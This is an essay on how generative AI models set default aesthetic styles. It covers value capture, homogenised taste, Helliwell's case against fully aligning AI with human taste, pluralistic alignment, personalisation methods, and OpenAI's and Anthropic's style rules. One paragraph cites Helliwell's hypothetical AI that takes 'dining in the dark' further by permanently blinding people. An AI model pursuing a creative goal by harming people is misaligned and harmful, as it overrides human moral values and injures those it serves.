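Users could still undergo a form of value capture that doesn't involve a score. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen describes the simplified version of a value as "typically" quantified, so it needn't be a number. For example, someone who illustrates a weekly newsletter might start with a vague but personal sense of how its pictures should feel. After a year of accepting the model's first attempt, she might adopt its default as her standard without deciding to, and only check whether each picture looks as clean as the last one.

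The novice, by contrast, will probably make only one invitation, and she would have relied just as much on someone else's taste if she had bought a printed card.

Premise 3 also needs qualifying. In an earlier paper, *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement* (2020), Nguyen asks why people want to reach aesthetic judgments for themselves when an expert could give them more accurate ones. He answers that appreciating art is like playing a game. Players try to win, but they often play for the sake of playing. Similarly, people try to judge a painting correctly, but what they value is the looking and thinking involved. On this view, aesthetic autonomy means doing the looking and thinking oneself.

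Even an excellent default could be a loss for someone, but only if they would have valued making the aesthetic decisions themselves. A couple might enjoy spending three evenings deciding how their wedding invitation should look, or they might be glad to skip that and write their vows. Nobody forms every taste independently, and people have good reason to save the effort for things they care about.

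The painter is already forming his own taste, and a default that he can change by asking does little to stop him. Guo and colleagues grant that a system may reasonably favour general preferences by default, so long as it follows explicit requests for something else. Their more political objection is to "pre-emptive governance", a term they take from the philosopher Seth Lazar. A developer who designs a model so that it can't produce certain styles removes the user's chance to resist. This is a serious objection to limits on what a model can produce, but it applies to a default only when people don't know that they can change it.

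### A world of shared taste would be worse

Even if nobody's autonomy suffered, a common default might still do harm by making tastes more alike:

1. A world in which everyone loved the same things would be worse than one in which tastes differ.
2. A default shared by millions of people moves the world towards shared taste.
3. So a shared default makes the world worse in one respect.

The philosopher Alexander Nehamas defends the first premise in *Only a Promise of Happiness* (2007), where he describes a world without disagreement about beauty as desolate. In his view, what people find beautiful is closely tied to their characters and helps distinguish them from one another, so if everyone's taste became the same, people would lose part of what makes them individuals.

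Riggle's work on aesthetic ideals supports a similar conclusion. He gives the example of Oliver, who loves Proust and Radiohead. Oliver is afraid of losing attachments that are partly his own, not of making a mistake.

A defender of Hume could object that disagreement has no value in itself. If two people disagree because one of them hasn't looked carefully, it would be better for that person to look again. That seems right, but many differences remain among people who have looked carefully, and these are the differences Nehamas and Riggle want to preserve.

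Premise 2 is harder to defend, because people can be surrounded by the same things without loving the same things. Most countries use one style of lettering on all their road signs, and nobody's individuality suffers. A default mostly determines the style when people don't care enough to specify one. The world that Nehamas fears would arrive only if people stopped wanting anything else, which depends on the uncertain claim that defaults change taste.

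Sameness can still be tiresome for other people, even though each couple may be delighted with its own wedding invitation. If three couples in ten use the same model's default for their invitations, a guest who goes to five weddings in a year has a 47% chance of getting at least two in that style. If the model instead picks at random from ten suitable styles, the guest's chance of getting at least two machine-made invitations in the same style falls to about 8%.

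Random variation would solve the guest's problem without giving the couples any more individuality. A style expresses someone's character only if it is connected to who they are or what they care about, and a randomly chosen style isn't. If a program randomly gives a novice a woodcut design, her invitation is unusual but no more personal. It would be more personal if she chose the woodcut because her grandfather was a printer.

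The argument against an aesthetic default is strongest for a painter who wants to make ugly work. Guo and colleagues point to Dada, which answered the First World War with deliberate ugliness, and to Fauvism and Expressionism, which people first rejected and later admired. But a glossy default might help such a painter stand out. It harms him only if the tools he relies on can't produce the ugliness he wants, or if audiences become so used to polish that they stop looking at anything else.

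### Whether AI should be fully aligned with human taste

Even a perfect survey of current preferences wouldn't solve the problem of changing tastes. In *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, Helliwell (2024) argues that AI systems shouldn't fully share human aesthetic values. People usually discuss the alignment problem, how to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, in connection with moral values such as human life. Helliwell extends it to art. She supports Martin Peterson's moderate view that AI should align with some human values but not with every human preference all the time.

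AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#14 Alice Helliwell*, an interview about the paper, sets out her reasoning:

1. A fully aligned system would make only what people already recognise as valuable.
2. People sometimes fail to recognise the value of a work until much later, as they did with van Gogh's paintings.
3. So a fully aligned system would never offer people such works.
4. Missing them would be a loss.

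One of the interviewers suggests that new art may appeal to values people already hold, such as beauty, while widening their idea of what is beautiful. In that case, a fully aligned system could still produce such art. Helliwell answers that a system has to infer people's values from what they say and do, so it can't learn a value they haven't yet recognised in themselves.

Helliwell's example of something new is weirdness. Image models have produced extra fingers and misplaced features, mistakes that a human artist wouldn't normally make. Some artists have sought them out, and Helliwell thinks people could come to value this quality in its own right. Krea's developers, however, trained a reward model to detect extra fingers. Both positions are reasonable, since extra fingers would spoil the novice's invitation, but the painter might want to keep them.

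Misalignment can also produce dull pictures. Helliwell notes that some computer vision systems rely more on texture than shape to classify pictures, while people do the opposite. A system trained on popular landscapes might infer that people like green rather than trees, and produce pictures with a lot of green. A system that tolerates more repetition than people do might keep making almost the same picture. The repetitive pictures current models produce look more like this than like van Gogh.

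The main weakness in using her argument to defend a model's odd taste is that people remember the rejected painters whom later generations came to admire and forget the far larger number whom nobody ever admired. Someone still has to recognize which departures from current taste are worth keeping. The painter can do this for himself. A model that gives him the ugly portrait he asked for is closely aligned with his taste, though not with average taste, so it doesn't need a taste of its own. The novice would gain nothing from a misaligned default, because she needs an invitation that her guests will like now.

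Helliwell doesn't recommend misalignment everywhere, and much of her paper concerns possible superintelligent systems. She gives the example of restaurants that serve dinner in the dark so that diners notice the food more, and imagines an AI system that admires the idea and takes it further by permanently damaging people's sight. Because a plan like this might be creative and still be one nobody should want, her case for letting AI depart from human taste depends on keeping AI aligned with human moral values.

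### A style doesn't have to be common to all

The final argument questions whether anyone needs to find a collective taste in the first place:

1. People need to combine their preferences into one decision only when they all have to live with the same result.
2. A law has to be the same for everyone, but the style of a letter or picture doesn't.
3. A model can give different people different styles at little extra cost.
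4. So developers who combine everyone's tastes into one default are solving a problem that need not arise.

A strong objection to the usual way of making a default is that no single style could please 100 users with different tastes as much as giving each of them their favourite. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) takes a related position on AI in general. It questions whether developers should align AI with people's preferences, and proposes that many different systems could serve different ends under standards suited to their roles.

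Premise 2 fails for work that many people have to share. Suppose a city health department wants a vaccination poster for 40 clinics. One official types the request, but thousands of patients will see the result, and the clinics can't print a separate version for each of them. If the official loves spare design and the patients resemble the 100 users, a compromise would please the patients more on average than following the official's taste. Someone therefore needs to consider the patients' collective taste, and also whether the poster will help them remember to book an appointment, since it is no use otherwise.

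However, the tastes that matter are those of the clinics' patients. A default based on raters elsewhere or on everyone who uses the model combines the wrong people's preferences. The department would learn more by showing patients three drafts in a waiting room.

A shared interface needs a consistent layout but can still leave room for personal taste. If 5,000 hospital staff used the same booking system, each person could choose their own colours and text size without bothering anyone. But if every screen had a different layout, a nurse couldn't tell a colleague on the phone where to click, and no training manual would match what people saw.

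Sharing a work doesn't always give its audience a say in how it looks. A hundred guests may receive the novice's invitation, but it is her wedding, and they can only fairly ask that the lettering be legible. Visitors to a gallery choose to look at the painter's portrait. If he painted the same face ten metres high opposite a primary school, the neighbours would have a fair objection, which they should take to whoever commissioned the mural. A developer who prevented the model from drawing ugly faces would settle their dispute badly and interfere with every other painter.

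Premise 3 also has a gap, because a model can only give people different styles if it has some information about what they want. When the novice makes her first request, the model has no information about her taste, so it can reasonably go by the preferences of people in general, which in the example means choosing the compromise style. If she rejects the first draft as too fussy, she probably isn't one of the 45 people who love ornate work. Among the other 55, the spare style averages 9.1 and the compromise 6.2, so the model should now give her the spare one.

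## Ways for a model to defer to users' tastes

A model that switches to spare design after a user rejects a fussy draft is deferring to her taste, because her preferences settle the style. It could also have done so in other ways:

- follow a style that she names or shows
- ask her what she wants
- predict her taste from choices she made earlier
- offer several different designs and let her pick
- vary its default, so that users who don't mention style don't all get the same one

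A model can follow a stated style only if the user knows what she wants and can express it. If the model varies its default style instead, she doesn't have to specify anything, but the variation doesn't reveal her taste. This is deference only in the weak sense that the developer's taste no longer determines every output.

Research on whose values AI systems should reflect makes similar distinctions. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen, Moore and colleagues define three kinds of pluralism. An Overton pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers to a question (the name comes from the Overton window, the range of views a society treats as acceptable). A steerably pluralistic model can answer from whichever perspective someone asks for. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a particular population would.

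Offering users drafts in several styles resembles Overton pluralism. Following their instructions or a learned profile of their tastes is a form of steerability, and asking them is one way to find out which style they want. Varying the default style is distributional pluralism only if each style appears as often as people prefer it.

These kinds of pluralism don't please users equally. In the earlier example of 100 users, a choice of three drafts or perfect steering gives everyone their favourite, for an average score of 9.7. A distributional model would match the spread of favourites, writing spare prose 45% of the time, ornate prose 45% and the middle style 10%. Its average score is about 5.5, lower than the 6.1 from giving everyone the compromise. Matching a population's tastes is useful for simulating that population, but a user who gets one draft wants it to suit their own taste.

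### Following a stated style

Krea 2 has two systems for turning a user's wishes into a picture. One, the prompt expander, rewrites short requests as the long descriptions that image models handle best. To train it, Lee and colleagues started with detailed captions, had another language model write the short, conversational requests that a user might have typed, and taught the expander to reproduce the captions from those requests. They then used reinforcement learning to reward expansions that led to better pictures, with separate checks that each expansion stayed faithful to the request. The training prompts included real requests and known failures, some from internal downvotes and bug reports.

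The image model's own training can also reward following the prompt separately from general appeal. Lee and colleagues break each prompt into requirements that a judge model can check one by one, instead of asking for a single overall verdict. An image can then be rewarded for including the harsh light a user requested, even if the model that scores general appeal rates harsh light poorly. But the same training stage penalises malformed bodies, so if a painter wants a lopsided face, the model might still correct it.

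Style references are for users who can show a style more easily than they can describe it. The user supplies one or more pictures, sets how strongly each should influence the result, and can blend several styles by weight. No clear line separates a picture's style from its content, and Lee and colleagues say that one of the most common failures was subject matter leaking from the reference into the new image. For example, a harbour painting supplied for its colours might also put boats behind a portrait. They developed a training method to reduce this leakage, but report no measurements of how much remains or how precisely the strength control works.

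Users with more skill can train a LoRA, a small set of additional parameters, on a collection of pictures. Lee and colleagues recommend training it with the Raw version of Krea 2 and then using it with the faster Turbo version.

The main drawback of all these controls is that they rely on the user to specify the style. People can't ask for a style they have never heard of, and the model still has to fill in whatever they leave out. Even a clear example isn't always enough, since most language models can't imitate a user's prose from a few samples.

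### Asking the user

Even when a wrong guess would be hard to fix, a question helps only if the user can answer it. A design novice may not know whether she wants a serif typeface for a wedding invitation, but she probably knows whether the wedding is formal.

A model can also state its assumption and carry on. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "state assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" among the more easily overridden rules in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives an example from a later version. A model comparing job offers may use a priority the person mentioned before, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets them correct it. For an invitation, the model could add a line saying it assumed a formal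 evening wedding. The line takes seconds to read and shows the novice a choice she can change.

Midjourney has tried asking users about their tastes in advance. According to niji・journey's *How do I enable Personalization?*, a help page for Midjourney's sister service, people had to set up a taste profile by ranking pictures before they could use version 7. Midjourney's *Personalization for Niji* estimates that rating 200 pictures takes about five minutes, or 0.6 seconds per picture for someone who goes on to make 500. The time per picture is short because the questions are general, but general answers may be a poor guide to a particular job. For example, someone who loves gloomy fantasy landscapes may not want one on a wedding invitation.

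### Learning from past choices

Midjourney's older documentation describes a process in which users choose between pairs of pictures, then add a short code to a prompt to apply the taste the system has learned. They can also enter another person's code to use that person's taste. Midjourney's *Profiles and Moodboards* announced a faster version that needs 40 ratings to start and is "fairly stable" by 200, though 2,000 improve it further. Users can keep several profiles, or build a moodboard from uploaded images instead of rating anything.

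These numbers are plausible. Suppose a user prefers the dimmer of two pictures 70% of the time. An estimate of that share would usually fall between 56% and 84% with 40 comparisons, between 64% and 76% with 200, and between 68% and 72% with 2,000. Building a real profile requires estimating many such preferences at once, which means also using patterns across users or accepting rougher estimates.

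Midjourney says that personalising its anime model changes every element of a picture, not only the style. Some users may enjoy the surprise, but someone who only wanted to change the lighting in a picture of a cat could get a different cat. The company also relies on profiles to make up for an unfinished default. *Midjourney V8 Prompting* (Crosley, 2026) dates the release of an early version 8 to 17 March 2026. Midjourney said at the time that it was still working on the default aesthetics, and urged people to turn personalisation up to its highest setting. Crosley concludes that creative control has moved from the prompt to the profile. If so, a profile can compete with the user's prompt much as the preferences learned by a reward model can, although the profile is supposed to reflect the user's own taste.

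Midjourney's announcements don't say how its system computes a profile. Research on personalised reward models shows one way to do it. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues replace the single score for everyone with a weighted sum:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

- $r_u(x,y)$ is the score that user $u$ would give output $y$ for prompt $x$.
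- $\phi_1$ to $\phi_K$ are base scores, learned from many people's choices and shared by all users.
- $w_{u,k}$ is how much user $u$ cares about base score $k$.

Suppose one base score rewards ornament and another rewards brevity. An ornate answer gets 1 for ornament and 0 for brevity, and a terse answer gets the reverse. A user who weights ornament at 0.8 and brevity at 0.2 would score the ornate answer 0.6 points higher and, under the Bradley-Terry formula, choose it about 65% of the time. Because the base scores already exist, a new user's choices only have to determine a few weights. Shenfeld and colleagues needed about ten responses per person, and in their human evaluation the personalised answers beat GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time.

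This economy can limit which tastes the model is able to learn. The base scores reflect distinctions that mattered to earlier raters, so there may be no set of weights that matches a taste none of them had. If nobody in the training data preferred a smeared portrait, the painter could rate pictures all afternoon without teaching the model what he likes.

### When personalisation serves some users badly

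An average win rate can also hide how much a method's success varies between users. A 67% win rate could mean that every user preferred the personalised answer two times out of three, or that two-thirds of users always preferred it and the rest never did.

Goree, Khoo and Crandall (2023), in *Correct for Whom?*, compared two ways of predicting which photographs people prefer. They asked people to choose between pairs of images from AADB, an existing dataset of rated photographs, and checked how well each method predicted those choices. The first method used AADB's existing scores, with the group's average as the correct answer. The second, few-shot personalisation, adjusted predictions to each individual using a handful of their ratings.

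Both represented some people's preferences significantly better than others'. Goree and colleagues also found it hard to predict when the existing scores would be right, or for whom, so a developer can't simply warn the people the system will serve badly or collect extra ratings from them. They advised against using benchmark datasets to evaluate personalised predictions. They connected the result to a feminist criticism of aesthetics, which holds that supposedly objective standards for subjective pleasures tend to favour some people. Their results suggest that personalisation, which might seem to answer that criticism, can reproduce the same inequality.

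The later *Visual Personalization Turing Test* (2026) counts a model as successful if a person or a calibrated model can't tell its output from something a particular individual might have made. Its supplement reports that, across four prompts, pictures made for the same profile resembled one another more than pictures made for different profiles. The personalisation therefore had a consistent effect and didn't give every profile the same generic look. But a consistent effect can still misjudge someone's taste, and the test images were synthetic, so this doesn't show whether real people with unusual tastes would be satisfied. An update to Goree and colleagues' test would report results for each user, including the worst-served tenth, instead of one average.

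### Offering several options

A model that shows several drafts doesn't have to predict the user's taste, but this only works if the drafts differ. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a prompt that makes them differ more. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one joke. In a stricter version, the user asks only for answers with a probability below 0.10.

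The proposal rests on an explanation of why models repeat themselves. Zhang and colleagues suggest that raters favour text that sounds typical, even when it isn't better, and write the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is how useful the answer really is, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the base model's probability for it, $\alpha$ measures the raters' bias towards typical text, and $\epsilon$ is noise. In the best solution to the usual tuning objective, the base model's probabilities are then raised to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$. If two jokes are equally good and the base model prefers one by 60% to 40%, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 and a drift penalty $\beta$ of 0.1 turn that into about 92% to 8%.

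To check whether raters prefer typical text, Zhang and colleagues compared 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The answer with the higher probability under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. This is good evidence that raters prefer typical text, but not that they prefer it because it is typical, since more probable text may also be clearer.

Verbalized Sampling is meant to get around the effect by asking a model for a distribution of jokes, for example, instead of a single joke. The typical response is then a spread of jokes rather than one particular joke. Zhang and colleagues tested this on several models with 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes. They used an automatic score, with a maximum of 100, to measure how different the answers were in meaning. In a separate study, 30 people per task rated how different pairs of answers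 were in plot, style or joke structure, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task and measure | One answer per request | List of answers | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, automatic | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Poems, human | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, automatic | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Stories, human | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, automatic | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
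| Jokes, human | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list alone produced about 90% of the improvement on both measures. The probabilities made more difference for stories, where people saw almost no gain from a plain list.

The later *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) left Verbalized Sampling out of its main experiments because it did about as well as, or worse than, a prompt asking for all the answers at once. On simple questions with up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities with the plain prompt and 87.2% when the prompt also asked for probabilities. With the instructions in the system prompt, the figures were 76.3% and 77.6%, so the placement of the instructions mattered more than asking for probabilities. These results suggest trying an ordinary list first, though they don't overturn the original result, since listing facts is a different task from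 writing stories.

Verbalized Sampling also shows that tuning hides some variety without destroying it. Zhang and colleagues tested Tülu 3 on poems after different stages of training. The base model scored 45.4% for variety. With ordinary requests, the score fell from 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning to 10.8% after direct preference optimisation, but with Verbalized Sampling it stayed at around 30%. Much of the sameness is therefore a default that users can change with the right prompt.

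It is less clear whether the options differ in style. When asked directly for a story about a bear, a model repeatedly began with an old bear ambling through a forest. Verbalized Sampling produced stories about a bear who works as a tax accountant in Seattle, one who descends from a constellation and one who wakes in a forest of glass. The plots have little in common, but all three are written in polished, slightly grand prose. Captions for pictures of an astronaut on a horse varied more visibly, from a storybook watercolour to a baroque oil painting, though Zhang and colleagues offer these as illustrations, not measurements.

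The main drawback is that the user has to read five drafts instead of one. Asking for many answers at once can also make each one worse. The basic version of the method lowered quality scores, especially for smaller models, but versions that had the model reason first or spread the work over several turns largely avoided this. A small set of drafts will also usually miss rare styles, since a style with a 2% chance of appearing in each draft has less than a 10% chance of appearing among five. Lowering the probability threshold in the prompt makes the answers more varied, which gives users some control. *PRISM* (2026), which is unrelated to the dataset of chatbot ratings with the same name, builds such a control into the sampling process, on the grounds that existing methods rarely let people adjust a model's variety on demand.

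### Varying the default

A model can also generate several options and show only one. Zhang and colleagues did this in simulated conversations, where only one reply can continue the dialogue. One model tried to persuade another to donate to Save the Children. At each turn, the model being persuaded wrote several possible replies, and the program picked one at random or according to the probabilities the model had stated. The resulting donations were closer to real people's than those from ordinary prompting, and GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small model fine-tuned on human conversations. But the replies were still more complex than people's, so random choice varied their content without removing this stylistic habit.

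The choice of probabilities matters too. When Claude 4 Sonnet named US states and gave each a probability, its averages over ten trials closely matched how often the states appear in RedPajama, a large collection of training text. This is distributional pluralism with web text as the population. A default style that varied in the same way would reproduce the web's most common styles, which may not be the ones users like.

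The main drawback of varying the default style is inconsistency. Someone illustrating a children's book may need twelve pictures that match. If the model picks among ten equally likely styles for each request, the second picture has only a 10% chance of matching the first. The model should therefore vary its style between projects but not within one, which requires it to detect when a new project has begun.

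### Users without a settled taste

Some users have not yet formed tastes that a model could defer to. A person who has never thought about typography will still click on one of two invitation designs, and the system will record the click as a preference. Midjourney's ratings, made at a second and a half per picture, are much better suited to capturing first impressions than to judging anything that takes longer to appreciate.

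A profile learned from such clicks can reflect chance rather than taste. Suppose a new profile starts with one point for bright pictures and one for dim ones. It shows pictures in proportion to the points, and each picture the user likes adds a point for its kind. If the user likes both kinds equally, every long-run split is equally likely, so there is a 40% chance that at least 80% of the points end up on one side. The user then appears to have a strong taste, but the imbalance came from chance in the first few pictures.

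A better design would record how often the user likes each kind of picture when it appears, instead of counting likes, and would keep showing some pictures from outside the profile. Neither step helps if exposure changes the user's taste. Zhang and colleagues cite the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like things more after encountering them often. If a model uses a profile to show someone mostly dim pictures, the user could come to like dim pictures more, and this growing satisfaction would look like evidence that the profile was right from the start.

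For someone still forming a taste, several contrasting options are better than an early profile because they show what else exists. That person would learn more from seeing three different invitation designs than from making 40 quick ratings. Midjourney's separate profiles help people whose tastes have changed, since they can start a new profile without losing the old one. Borrowing a stranger's profile could also help people discover new styles, much as browsing a friend's bookshelves helps them discover books.

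### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish about style

OpenAI's rules have moved towards deference. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) uses the term "guidelines" for default instructions that context can override without an explicit request. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly permitted swearing. OpenAI wanted as many instructions as possible to be guidelines, to "avoid being paternalistic". Its February 2025 announcement of this version also described a default conversational style, "warm, empathetic, and helpful", and default guidance on formatting. In October 2025, OpenAI specified that personalisation should never override anything above the guideline level.

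On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The revision "retires most detailed style guidance", according to the company's release notes, collected in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Infobae reports that OpenAI did this because the form of an answer should follow each user's preferences, which vary with language, culture and the individual, and which feedback and context help to reveal. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection covers how the model should use conversations and memories to infer what people want.

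Users can explicitly ask for an answer from a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't infer that wish from what it thinks they would like to hear. This rule is firmer than those for formatting because a wrong guess about someone's politics can mislead them, which is worse than wasting a minute of their time with unwanted bullet points.

A model still has a default style when the guidance is removed. On the day OpenAI published the new version of its Model Spec, it also made GPT-6's answers in ChatGPT more concise and less flattering on the free and cheapest plans, but didn't change the main model on the Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a similar change in May, which reduced overly long and bullet-heavy replies. Both changes may well be improvements, but OpenAI made them for millions of people at once, and the shorter Model Spec gives outsiders less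 to compare such decisions with. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* notes that OpenAI also admits its current models don't fully reflect the new document. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in hard cases.

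Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, also treats many behaviours as defaults that users and the businesses deploying Claude can change within limits. For example, users can ask for blunt criticism or crude language. Anthropic expects Claude to adapt its tone and style to the setting and to legitimate requests, but wants its underlying values and personality to stay the same. This approach starts from a character that Anthropic has chosen, whereas OpenAI emphasises inferring each user's preferences. The two approaches may produce similar answers when a user asks for short sentences and no lists. They are more likely to differ when the user gives no instructions about style, because traits such as warmth or playfulness affect how a model writes, and it is hard to keep a personality constant without keeping some of its style.
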